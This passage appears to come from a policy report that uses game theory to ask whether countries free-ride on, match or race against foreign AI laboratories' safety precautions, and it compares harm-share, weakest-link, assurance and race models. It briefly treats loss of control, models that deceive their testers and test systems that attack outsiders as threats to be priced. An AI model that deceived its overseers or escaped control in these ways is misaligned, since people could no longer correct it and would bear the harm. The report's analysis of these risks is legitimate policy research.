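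The harm share a government uses is thus partly a political choice. Two American administrations counted damage to foreigners in full when weighing the benefits of climate rules, which is more than the harm-share model predicts. But each time, the next administration reversed the decision. A laboratory rule that passes a cost-benefit test only when harm to foreigners is included could be just as short-lived.

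The 2025 memo also combines doubt about the danger with indifference to harm abroad. Clark refuses to put a price on emissions because the uncertainties are "too great", and the memo lists among them whether human emissions are changing the climate at all. Estimates of AI catastrophe rest on far less evidence than estimates of climate damage, so an administration that applied the memo's standard to AI would give no weight to Shulman and Thornley's $646 billion figure.

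### Measures in the gap between national and global value

A safety measure falls into the gap when it costs more than it is worth to the host country but less than it is worth to the world. A measure that cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would be worth any likely price to the host country alone, at least if its government believed the number. But a single rule probably reduces the risk by much less.

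Suppose that delaying one new model for a month costs $10 billion and lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million. The delay prevents 340 expected American deaths, worth $3.4 billion, so a government that counts only Americans will not order it. Worldwide, it prevents about 8,200 expected deaths, worth $82 billion at the American value per life. Poorer governments use lower values, but even if the value of a life is proportional to national income, the worldwide benefit is about $14 billion, which still exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley consider a larger example, a $1 trillion programme that cuts the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a coalition of countries that split the cost.

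A country's self-interest is mostly enough to make it require cheap precautions. Checking that a test machine is really offline and keeping records of what internal models do both cost very little. A host government that believes there is even a modest danger should want both for its own citizens' sake. It also has a strong reason to make laboratories protect their model files from rival states, even though that is expensive, because half or more of the harm from a theft could fall on the host country.

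Some safety measures are worthwhile for the world but not for the country that imposes them. These include long delays, leaving a powerful model unused inside the company while engineers study it, and the later weeks of testing, after most of the easy problems have been found. All of these reduce a laboratory's income and possibly its lead over foreign rivals.

National self-interest doesn't justify some cheaper measures that would be worthwhile globally, because almost all their benefits go to foreigners. A British test that strays onto the internet will usually hit a computer in another country, so British taxpayers get only a few percent of the benefit from preventing it. If the United States told every government which encryption algorithms were weak, banks around the world could replace them sooner, but the United States would gain very little and take on a greater risk of a leak.

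## Does one country's caution replace another's or make it more worthwhile?

According to the free-riding forecast, country B does not regulate its laboratory because country A has already removed some of the danger. This reasoning holds only if more caution by A makes B's caution less worthwhile. Economists call the two countries' efforts strategic substitutes in that case, and strategic complements if more effort by one makes the other's more worthwhile. If the efforts are independent, B's best choice is the same whatever A does.

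Whether one country's caution replaces another's or makes it more worthwhile depends on how their efforts combine. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) compared three rules, under which everyone's protection equals the sum of all efforts, the smallest effort or the largest one. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates them with city walls. If the defence depends on the strength of a single wall, every builder's work counts. If attackers can climb over at the lowest point, only that point counts. If there are several walls, perhaps only the highest counts. AI may need a fourth rule, because some people expect that only the race winner's system will matter.

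In each of the next four examples, a lax laboratory exposes every country to an expected loss of 10, and a strict one to an expected loss of 2. Strictness in one laboratory can therefore reduce a country's expected loss by at most 8.

### Efforts that add up

The harms from the hacking accidents of 2026 simply add up. Each break-in had its own victims, and an accident at one laboratory did not make an accident at another less harmful. Each country expects to lose 20 if both laboratories are lax, 12 if one is strict and 4 if both are. A reduces its expected loss by 8 by being strict, whether B is strict or lax, so the two countries' efforts are independent. B may still do less than its share because it ignores the harm its accidents do to A, but it has no reason to relax when A becomes careful.

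Efforts become substitutes when both countries work on the same problem and the first efforts bring most of the benefit. For example, if both pay programmers to look for flaws in the same open-source software, the first team repairs the worst flaws and leaves less for the second to do. In Varian's model of this case, the country with the higher benefit relative to its cost pays for everything and the other pays nothing. A country can gain by visibly deciding first to do nothing, because the other may then pay for everything.

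### The weakest link

Suppose laboratories in countries A and B have discovered the same way to break a common form of encryption. A thief who wants it will go to whichever laboratory is easier to rob. Each country then expects to lose 10 if either laboratory has poor security and 2 if both have good security. Good security in A reduces each country's expected loss by 8 if B's security is also good, but by nothing if B's is poor, so the two countries' efforts are perfect complements.

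Varian shows that each country will match the other's effort, up to the level it would want for itself. Many outcomes are therefore stable, including one in which neither does anything. If one country moves first and the other can see what it has done, they reach the best of these outcomes, because the first knows that the second will match it. But the country with the least to gain relative to its cost still determines the level of protection. Adding laboratories also makes the problem worse when their costs differ, since each new one may be the weakest.

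Hirshleifer concluded that countries' caution would fall short by much less under the weakest-link rule than when their efforts simply add up, and by more when only the best effort counts. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people play all three versions and found the predicted pattern. However, the players took turns, which is the arrangement that helps most in a weakest-link game. To copy it, governments would need to see how well foreign laboratories protect their secrets, which they mostly can't.

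### The best single effort

If a laboratory in country A invents a reliable way to detect when a model is deceiving its testers, and publishes it, laboratories in country B can use it too. Inventing the same method again adds nothing. Paying for the research is therefore worth 8 to B if A does not pay and nothing if A does, so the two countries' efforts are substitutes. Holzinger's *Common Goods, Matrix Games and Institutional Response* classifies this as a chicken game, in which each side would rather pay than go without but would most like the other to pay.

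Because research can fail, both countries still have some reason to try. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) models two players who each choose the probability that their own safeguard will work. One working safeguard protects both players, and the cost of each safeguard rises with the square of its probability of working. With one plausible choice of costs, a player alone would aim for an 80% chance of success. When there are two, each aims for only 44%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 69%, so both are less safe than a player would be alone.

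Someone will probably still pay for a single best effort. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* describes these as goods that countries can supply "unilaterally or minilaterally", that is, alone or in a small group. The usual example is defending the Earth against an asteroid, and one rich country could be the privileged group that pays for it. AI Impacts (2016) applied Barrett's categories to advanced AI and classed the technical problem of controlling such a system with asteroid defence. This is compatible with Hirshleifer's more pessimistic result, since a privileged group may still fund too little of the good.

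A published technique also has no effect until a laboratory uses it. B's developer may have to spend computing time on it and delay a model, and B then faces the same choice between strictness and laxity as before, though strictness is less burdensome. A also might not publish the technique. Blomquist and colleagues point out that better methods of interpreting a model could improve oversight but also help developers build more capable, riskier systems, so a government may want to keep these methods from a rival.

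### When only the winner's system matters

Suppose the first laboratory to build AI far beyond human ability decides what happens to everyone. The loser's safety measures then make no difference. If A and B are equally likely to win, A's strictness protects people only in the half of cases where A wins, so it is worth 4 on average, whatever B does.

Caution takes time, though, and the delay may change who wins. Suppose a strict country has only a 25% chance of beating a lax one. When both are lax, each country expects to lose 10. If only A becomes strict, B's lax system still has a 75% chance of winning, and the expected loss falls only to 8. If both are strict, it is 2. Becoming strict thus reduces A's expected loss by 2 when B is lax and by 6 when B is strict, so the efforts are complements. This leaves out whatever A would gain by winning, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of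 Frontier AI* (2026) treats as an obstacle separate from the shared danger.

### Interdependent security

A second catastrophe does not always add to the damage from the first, because a country that one accident has destroyed has nothing more to lose. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, analyzed how this affects incentives, using the example of two airlines that transfer luggage to each other. Each airline can pay to screen the bags it checks in, but has no time to screen bags transferred from the other.

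In their example, an airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of loading a bomb that destroys its own plane and a 10% chance of passing one to the other airline. A lost plane costs 1,000 and screening costs 185. If the other airline screens, screening saves an expected 200, which is more than it costs. If the other airline doesn't, there is a 10% chance that its bomb will destroy the plane anyway, so screening saves only 180, which is less than it costs. So either both airlines screen or neither does. Both are better off if both screen, because each then pays 185 instead of losing an expected 280.

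Something like this happened in 1988. Terrorists checked in a bag in Malta, where security was minimal, and it travelled through Frankfurt to London, where it went onto Pan Am flight 103. Airport staff in Frankfurt and London didn't inspect the bag because they assumed that staff in Malta had. The bag exploded over the Scottish town of Lockerbie.

Heal and Kunreuther (2004) generalise the model in *Interdependent Security* and show that the airlines' efforts are complements because "you only die once". If losses added up, neither airline's decision would depend on the other's. They also analyse vaccination, where the efforts are substitutes. A perfect vaccine protects the recipient from infection by anyone, and becomes less valuable as other people get vaccinated and stop spreading the disease. Post-quantum encryption is similar in this respect, since B's banks need it less urgently if foreign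 laboratories keep their secrets well.

### A game between two countries

The airline logic also applies to two countries that have one laboratory each. In this example, a lax laboratory has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a strict one has a 2% chance, independent of the other laboratory. Each country loses 100 if a catastrophe happens, whichever laboratory causes it, and a second catastrophe would add no further loss.

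The world avoids catastrophe only if neither laboratory causes one. If both are lax, the probability of that is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the total risk is 19%. If one becomes strict, the risk falls to 1 − 0.98 × 0.9, or 11.8%, and if both do, it falls to 3.96%.

If B is lax, being strict cuts A's expected loss from 19 to 11.8, a reduction of 7.2. If B is strict, it cuts A's expected loss from 11.8 to 3.96, a reduction of 7.84. The second reduction is larger because B is then less likely to cause the catastrophe that A is trying to prevent. The same calculation applies to B, so A's caution gives B slightly more reason to be careful. At least for dangers of this kind, a government misjudges its own interest if it does nothing because another country has already removed some of the danger.

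B may have a better reason to do nothing, because it might give up too much by being strict. Let g be what a country gives up by being strict, in the same units as the losses. If g is below 7.2, each country is strict whatever the other does. If g is between 7.2 and 7.84, they are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to be strict if it is confident the other will be.

When g is between 7.84 and 15.04, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by being lax whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint strictness. If g is 10, for example, each expects to lose 19 when both are lax and 13.96, including the cost of strictness, when both are strict. If only A is strict, A expects to lose 21.8 and B 11.8. When g is above 15.04, strictness costs each country more than it would save even if both adopted it, so both prefer to be lax.

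*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that help AI companies cooperate on safety, and most of them can be quantified in the example with g at 10. Each country would gain 5.04 from joint strictness. A country that is strict alone loses 2.8 compared with joint laxity, and a country that abandons joint strictness gains 2.16. Cooperation becomes easier as the gain from joint strictness grows and the other two amounts shrink. Trust is another of the conditions, but it would not help on its own here, because a country that fully trusted its rival to be strict would still gain 2.16 by being lax.

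### When the risks are large

Now suppose that a lax laboratory has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe and a strict one 5%. The total risk is 75% if both laboratories are lax, 52.5% if only one is, and 9.75% if both are strict. A's strictness therefore lowers the total risk by 22.5 percentage points if B is lax and by 42.75 points if B is strict, so B's caution nearly doubles the value of A's.

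| What the two countries do | Cost of strictness (g) if the risks are 10% and 2% | Cost of strictness (g) if the risks are 50% and 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Both are strict, whatever the other does | Below 7.2 | Below 22.5 |
| Assurance game | 7.2 to 7.84 | 22.5 to 42.75 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 7.84 to 15.04 | 42.75 to 65.25 |
| Both prefer joint laxity | Above 15.04 | Above 65.25 |

The width of the assurance range is 100 times the square of the amount by which strictness cuts a laboratory's risk. A cut of 8 percentage points gives a width of 0.64, and a cut of 45 points gives 20.25. If a laboratory's risk were 1% when lax and 0.2% when strict, strictness would be worth about 0.8 whether or not the other laboratory was strict, so the two efforts would be practically independent.

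In the assurance range, a government's beliefs about foreign laboratories can determine whether it should be strict. If g is 30 and the risks are 50% and 5%, A should be strict if it thinks there is at least a 37% chance that B will be. Convincing evidence of B's precautions could therefore lead A to match them. The same dependence can also produce fatalism. If B's laboratory had a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, cutting A's own risk from 50% to 5% would be worth only 4.5 to A.

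Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a more elaborate model. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, and danger begins when the more advanced one gets ahead of a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. A disaster ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, the only stable outcome is a race. When it is high, the firms keep pace with the threshold out of self-interest. At intermediate risk, both outcomes are stable, and one firm can't bring about the better one just by slowing down. In one of their examples, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced too.

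Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms, but they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. They find that restraint is harder to sustain when each side can hide its newest models until release, because either side can then build a lead before the other responds. Deploying models internally before release delays the other side's response in this way.

People seem to make their caution conditional on a rival's. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants responded to their opponent's earlier moves, and those who were behind took more risks. A safe move advanced a player by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5, and the player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). The experiment is evidence that people reciprocate, but each player's unsafe moves endangered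 only that player, so it can't show whether people would free-ride on a rival's caution when both share the danger.

### A country with no laboratory

Country C has no frontier developer, but it would also lose 100 in a catastrophe. It has no choice to make in the game, so its expected loss of 19, 11.8 or 3.96 depends only on what A and B do. About four fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China, and most of their governments are in roughly C's position.

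C has no laboratory to regulate, so it would be odd to call it a free-rider for not regulating one, but it could contribute money. When g is 10 and both laboratories are lax, A would lose 2.8 by becoming strict alone, while C would gain 7.2. If C paid A 3, A and C would both be better off, and B would benefit without paying anything.

Even perfect cooperation between A and B, the countries that have laboratories, can leave countries outside the agreement, such as C, with too little protection. Suppose g is 18. A and B would each save 15.04 from joint strictness, less than the 18 it would cost each of them, so they would agree to stay lax. Yet joint strictness would save the three countries 45.12 in total, for a total cost of 36.

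### Which case fits which danger

| AI danger or safeguard | How efforts combine | What A saves if B does nothing | What A saves if B acts too | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models attack outsiders during tests | Harms add up | 8 | 8 | Independent |
| Loss of control, if the risk is small | Either laboratory can cause the one catastrophe | 7.2 | 7.84 | Weak complements |
| Loss of control, if the risk is large | Either laboratory can cause the one catastrophe | 22.5 | 42.75 | Strong complements |
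| Theft of a dangerous secret that both laboratories hold | The weakest link decides | 0 | 8 | Complements |
| The first laboratory's AI decides everyone's future | Only the winner's system matters | 2 | 6 | Complements |
| A published safety technique | The best single effort serves all | 8 | 0 | Substitutes |

Few real dangers fit one row exactly. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) treats the weakest-link and best-shot rules as the extremes of a range that includes "weaker link" and "better shot" cases. Loss of control may be closer to the weakest link than the two-country game implies, because laboratories use similar methods and could share a hidden flaw. In the extreme case, any laboratory without strict precautions would run into the same flaw, so the risk stays at 10% until both countries are strict. A's strictness is then worth nothing if B is lax and 8 if B is strict.

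Experts disagree partly because they look at different parts of the problem. AI Impacts classifies technical research as a single best effort, but a promise not to seize the benefits of advanced AI for one country as "mutual restraint", Barrett's term for a good that countries supply by not doing something. Blomquist and colleagues likewise class breakthroughs in verification as best-shot, but basic monitoring of laboratories as weakest-link, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. Both views can be right, and together they imply that a country could free-ride on foreign research but would still have good reason to match foreign security.

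Other disagreements are about the facts. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes laboratories' choice as a prisoner's dilemma. On the figures used here, that is right when risks are moderate and precautions are costly. But someone who thinks a lax laboratory has a 50% chance of causing harm should expect an assurance game, or even voluntary strictness, at many of the same precaution costs. With g at 10, moving from the smaller risks to the larger ones turns a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which both countries are strict without any agreement.

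Experts also disagree about whether one country's restraint could be enough. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, Anthropic believes that a meaningful pause would need several leading laboratories in several countries to agree. Fudan University's summary of the company's view adds that a laboratory that paused alone would accomplish much less. In *America First*, however, the blogger mtslive raises the possibility that holding back American models might slow both countries, if Chinese developers advance mainly by borrowing from public American models. American caution would then affect Chinese laboratories without any decision by China's government. It would only slow them down, though, and a laboratory that is a year behind can still be careless with the models it has.

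## Is the obstacle free-riding or the race to lead?

This report has so far treated cost as the only thing that discourages countries from being strict about safety. But a country that tests its models for longer may also fall behind one that doesn't, an objection that American politicians and AI companies often raise. A free-riding government welcomes a rival's caution because it makes everyone safer, while a government racing to lead welcomes it because it slows the rival down. Both may be lax at home, but for different reasons, so a remedy that works on one may have no effect on the other.

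### Adding a lead to the game

The two-country game can include both free-riding and the race to lead. As before, a lax laboratory has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each country loses 100, a strict one has a 2% chance, and strictness reduces a country's payoff by g. Now suppose that if only one country is lax, it also gains a lead worth w and its rival loses w. If both are strict or both are lax, neither gains a lead.

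Suppose g is 2, so that a country gives up little by being strict. With no lead to win, both countries would be strict, because strictness saves each of them at least 7.2. If a lead is worth 8, both are lax. When B is strict, A expects to lose 5.96 by being strict and 3.8 by being lax. When B is lax, A expects to lose 21.8 by being strict and 19 by being lax. A therefore does better by being lax whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Each expects to lose 19 as a result, although each would expect to lose only 5.96 if both were strict.

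The table sets this beside the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which g was 10 and there was no lead to win.

| What the countries do | A's expected loss, free-riding only (g = 10, w = 0) | A's expected loss, race to lead (g = 2, w = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Both are lax | 19 | 19 |
| Only A is strict | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| Only B is strict | 11.8 | 3.8 |
| Both are strict | 13.96 | 5.96 |

In both columns, a country gains 2.16 by abandoning joint strictness and loses 2.8 by being strict alone. These figures match because each government compares what strictness saves it with g + w, which is 10 in both columns. But w cancels out when the countries compare joint strictness with joint laxity, because neither country is ahead in either case. Joint strictness is therefore worth 13.04 to each country in the race and only 5.04 to each free-rider, so racing countries have more to gain from an agreement.

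Racing countries have less to gain from cheaper safety than free-riders do. If precautions became free, g would fall to zero and both free-riders would become strict. The racing countries would still be lax, because a lead is worth 8 and strictness can save only 7.84.

One way to tell the motives apart is to imagine that the rival's laboratory closes. Strictness would then save the remaining country 8. The free-rider would stay lax, because strictness costs it 10 and it ignores the benefit to foreigners. The racing country would become strict at once, because only the fear of being overtaken had kept it lax.

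The obstacle probably differs between countries. A country whose best laboratory is years behind has almost no chance of taking the lead, so if its government is lax, the likelier reasons are cost or doubt about the danger. Fear of losing the lead matters most in the United States and China.

### Where the race models come from

Most models of the AI race are based on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model. Each team's capability determines how fast it could build a transformative AI without precautions, and taking precautions slows it down. The fastest team wins, and if it was careless, there may be a disaster that also harms the losers.

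Suppose a team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and the other team winning safely at 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing. Removing all the risk would slow a team by 1 unit, removing half would slow it by 0.5, and the leader is 0.2 units ahead. If the follower minds losing as much as a disaster (e = 1), it will skip every precaution if that lets it overtake. The leader can then remove only 20% of the risk without being overtaken, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

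If e is 0.5, the leader can take 0.4 units of precaution without giving the follower a reason to overtake. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own precautions below 0.2, so winning would be worth at most 0.2 on average. Losing to a leader with a 40% chance of a safe outcome is also worth 0.2, half of 0.4. If e is 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution. Safety costs no money in this model, so the whole danger comes from the teams' wish to be first.

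Later models also account for what the teams know and how they divide their resources. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) compare races in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. They also study how decisive a race is, meaning how much a small lead improves a team's chance of winning.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and a disaster becomes more likely. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though building the technology has become a bad bet for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would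 hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. A government convinced that its rival will go ahead could reason the same way.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that extra resources can make firms safer when there are few firms, because they can then do more safety work, but make a disaster more likely when there are many. If one firm could convincingly commit to caution, they expect its competitors to slow down too.

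### Three laboratories in a race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan tries to measure how much each motive contributes. In the paper's model, three laboratories already have AI that can automate AI engineering, and they race towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the future profits of all three. Otherwise, one of them wins a commercial prize, and arriving early improves its chances. A laboratory that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

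Delay lowers the risk by giving safety researchers more time to learn before the most dangerous models arrive. Gan calculates how much risk one more month of delay must remove before a laboratory will accept it. If one rule bound all three laboratories, the month would need to remove 0.25%, which is the cost of waiting for the profits at an interest rate of 3% a year. A racing laboratory accepts the month only if it removes at least 8.3%. These percentages are sums of the monthly hazard, so they are not quite the same as percentage points of the final probability.

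Gan divides the 8.3% into 0.25 percentage points for discounting, 0.50 for the harm to rivals that the laboratory doesn't count, and 7.5 for the contest. By arriving a month earlier, a laboratory gains 0.25% because its profits come sooner and 2.5% because its chances of winning improve, or 2.75% in total. Because it bears only a third of the harm that its speed adds, it keeps speeding up until the harm to all three laboratories is three times its own gain, or 8.25%.

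Two thirds of the 7.5 that Gan assigns to the contest arises only because each laboratory ignores the harm to the other two. This is why free-riding is so hard to separate from the contest as a motive. The table shows what happens when Gan removes one or both motives.

| What the laboratories consider | Risk a month's delay must remove | Computing power spent on capability | Probability of catastrophe |
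|---|---|---|---|
| Racing: a contest, and only a third of the harm counted | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| No contest, a third of the harm counted | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| A contest, with the harm from their own research counted in full | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| A common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

If Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%. Under the common rule it is 6%, so by this measure the contest explains 91% of the gap. If Gan first makes the laboratories count all the harm from their research, the risk falls to 33%, and the contest explains only the remaining 39%. The two shares average about 65%. Neither order is more correct than the other, because each motive raises the risk mostly by amplifying the other motive.

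Much of this result comes from the inputs. The 75% risk and the race's 18-month length come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability, then chose a contest strong enough to make them do so. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be if the race were this fast and this dangerous, but it can't show that a contest drives real laboratories.

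If the risk is 25% instead of 75%, the contest explains either 69% or 20% of the gap, and 44% on average. Below a risk of about 12%, uncounted harm and impatience for profits are enough to make laboratories race at that speed even without the contest. Someone who thinks the danger is modest should therefore attribute more of the gap to uncounted harm, which is the motive closest to free-riding.

In Gan's model, if only one laboratory adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their capability research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk falls to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement that a rule for everyone would bring. If all three laboratories must spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, they respond by racing harder, and the risk falls only to 54%. Under the common rule, the same safety spending would bring it to 4%. The White House Accord that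 American companies signed in September 2026 does not slow the race in the model, because it sets no limit on speed.

The players in this model are firms, and the common rule maximises their combined value without counting the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. A government should count at least its own citizens, but it may also value military superiority more than a company values market leadership. Gan deals with restraint between countries in a separate paper. The risk in this model also rises with the number of players, from 53% with two racing laboratories to 81% with four.

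### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

In the experiment mentioned earlier, from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han had 338 people play in pairs. Each pair played at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Unsafe moves were faster and had a higher immediate payoff. They also raised a player's own risk of a setback if that player won or drew the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

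Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. A player's general willingness to take risks didn't predict unsafe moves either.

Among the other patterns, the clearest was that players copied their opponents. The odds that a player would choose an unsafe move were almost twice as high after the opponent had made one. Being a step behind raised the odds by about a third, but only when both players had just made a safe move. After making an unsafe move themselves, players were, if anything, more likely to make another when they were ahead.

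The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is thus weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect is only just statistically significant when the analysis accounts for each player's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant when it doesn't (p = 0.113). It may be more important that players were no more cautious at a 90% risk than at a 60% risk, because many arguments for cooperation assume that governments will slow down once they understand how dangerous the race is. However, the players were risking only a small payment, far less than a government would have at stake.

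### Which game are the United States and China playing?

In a prisoner's dilemma, a government should be lax even if it fully trusts its rival to be strict, whereas in an assurance game it should be strict if it trusts its rival enough. Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that joint restraint would be better than a race, but they disagree about whether a country would gain by racing against a rival that holds back.

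Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that it would not. They discuss superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who want the United States to race for it assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption and ask what else follows from it.

A system that can defeat a nuclear power can also destroy the country that built it if its developers lose control. A rival that saw such a system coming might bomb the data centres before it was finished. Even if neither happened, the few people controlling the system would have enough power to overthrow their own government. Winning the race would therefore be little better than losing it. In one illustration, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other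 scores 0.

With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will. The result depends heavily on the score of 2 for racing alone. A government that expected to win, keep control of the system and remain a democracy might score it at 12, and the game would then be a prisoner's dilemma.

The two-country game shows how the danger affects this choice. A lead is worthless after a catastrophe, so its value, w, counts only if none happens, and g is still 2. When a lax laboratory has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a strict one 2%, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma once a lead is worth about 7. When the chances are 50% and 5%, a lead must be worth about 86, close to the 100 lost in a catastrophe, and between 43 and 86 the countries are in an assurance game. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion therefore fits the view that racing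 is very dangerous. Someone who puts the danger at 10% should expect a prisoner's dilemma unless a lead is worth very little.

Others have reached similar conclusions. Boris Babic and Brian Wong (Fortune, 2026) compare the two countries to hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. The stag stands partly for avoiding mistakes, such as an escalation that begins because one side overestimates the other. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

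*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, aims to represent the policy debate in a mathematically neutral model so that policymakers can compare strategies. The blog post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives an example of an arms race that does fit the prisoner's dilemma. Building nuclear weapons lowers a country's payoff by 1, but a country that has them first can take 2 from its opponent. Each country does better by building them whatever its opponent does, yet if both build them, both end up 1 worse off than if neither had. The example includes no shared danger that would discourage either side from building.

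Some of the disagreement arises because people describe different choices. Katzke and Futerman ask whether a country should build superintelligence at all. Deciding whether to test for three more weeks puts far less danger and a much smaller lead at stake. The United States and China could be in an assurance game over superintelligence and a prisoner's dilemma over testing.

Repetition can also make cooperation worthwhile in a prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the two countries as a series of interactions. Suppose they play the game with g = 2 and w = 8 every year, and each stays strict until the other is lax, then stays lax forever. A country that cheats gains 2.16 in the first year and loses 13.04 in every later year. Cheating is therefore not worthwhile as long as each year matters at least 14%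 as much as the one before. For the free-riders in the first table, who gain less from cooperating, the threshold is 30%.

This works only if a country can detect cheating and still respond to it. If a lead settles the contest permanently, the cheat can't be punished afterward. So the belief that superintelligence would be decisive makes cooperation harder to enforce, even though Katzke and Futerman use the same belief to show that cooperation is worthwhile.

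### The case for racing

If a government is sure that its rival will race, racing is the better choice in an assurance game as well as in a prisoner's dilemma. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence that it builds. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as a loss of control. The United States therefore builds it, because 10% is less than 20%. An agreement would change this decision only if it brought the chance of China building one below 10%.

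An essay in Lawfare disputes the fear that the country that loses the AI race will be dominated at best, and at worst destroyed in a one-sided war. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) start from the expectation that AI could greatly amplify a state's power. Vice President Vance told the Paris AI summit in 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and warned that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for military and intelligence purposes.

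There is also a safety argument for being ahead. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a longer lead lets the leader take more precautions. If e, the enmity between teams, is 1 and the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.5, the risk of disaster falls from 80% to 50%. A government that trusts its own laboratories more than its rival's therefore has a legitimate reason to want a longer lead. But this is a better argument for guarding model files against theft than for lax testing, because a laboratory that gets ahead by skipping precautions can't then take them without giving up the lead.

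### Abiri's reply

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) asks whether deregulation would make a country more secure, as its supporters promise, rather than whether cooperation would be preferable. He calls their position the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that no safety gain from oversight could justify even a month's delay. He thinks it rests on three assumptions: that a lead will last, that rules slow companies down a great deal, and that racing will make the country safer overall.

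Abiri argues that a lead would not last, citing figures from Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 that show the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrinking from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. In the game, this means a small w. The figures are good evidence about ordinary commercial leads, but people who expect AI to speed up its own development will not find them decisive, because they think a lead of a few months could be enough at the end of the race.

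Abiri's evidence that rules do little to slow innovation comes largely from environmental regulation, where researchers have found generally small effects on competitiveness. He adds that companies report smoother development under well-designed rules. His claim may well hold for record-keeping or security, but it is less convincing for the precautions that matter most in a race, since a rule that makes a laboratory wait three months before using a model delays the laboratory by three months. Even if rules imposed almost no burden, a valuable enough lead would still make both countries lax in the game with g = 2.

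Abiri's strongest argument is that a race without rules would harm the security of the winner as well as the loser. He expects it to give adversaries better tools for information warfare in the near term, and then to put the means of making biological weapons within reach of many more people. In the long term, he expects countries to deploy systems they cannot control. If he is right, supporters of the race have overestimated w, because what a country gives up to get ahead makes its lead less valuable.

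Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, agree that the benefits of winning may be smaller than supporters believe, since it is not obvious that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. They also argue that racing raises the risk of nuclear instability and makes technical safety research less likely to succeed. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small advantage in frontier models would produce military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also matter.

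The Lawfare essay argues that a close contest is a reason not to race. When two powers are level, neither can be confident of winning, and a truce that lets both obtain the technology at about the same time would preserve the existing balance of power. Those who favour racing, by contrast, often treat a close contest as the most urgent reason to hurry.

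## What have governments done with their own developers?

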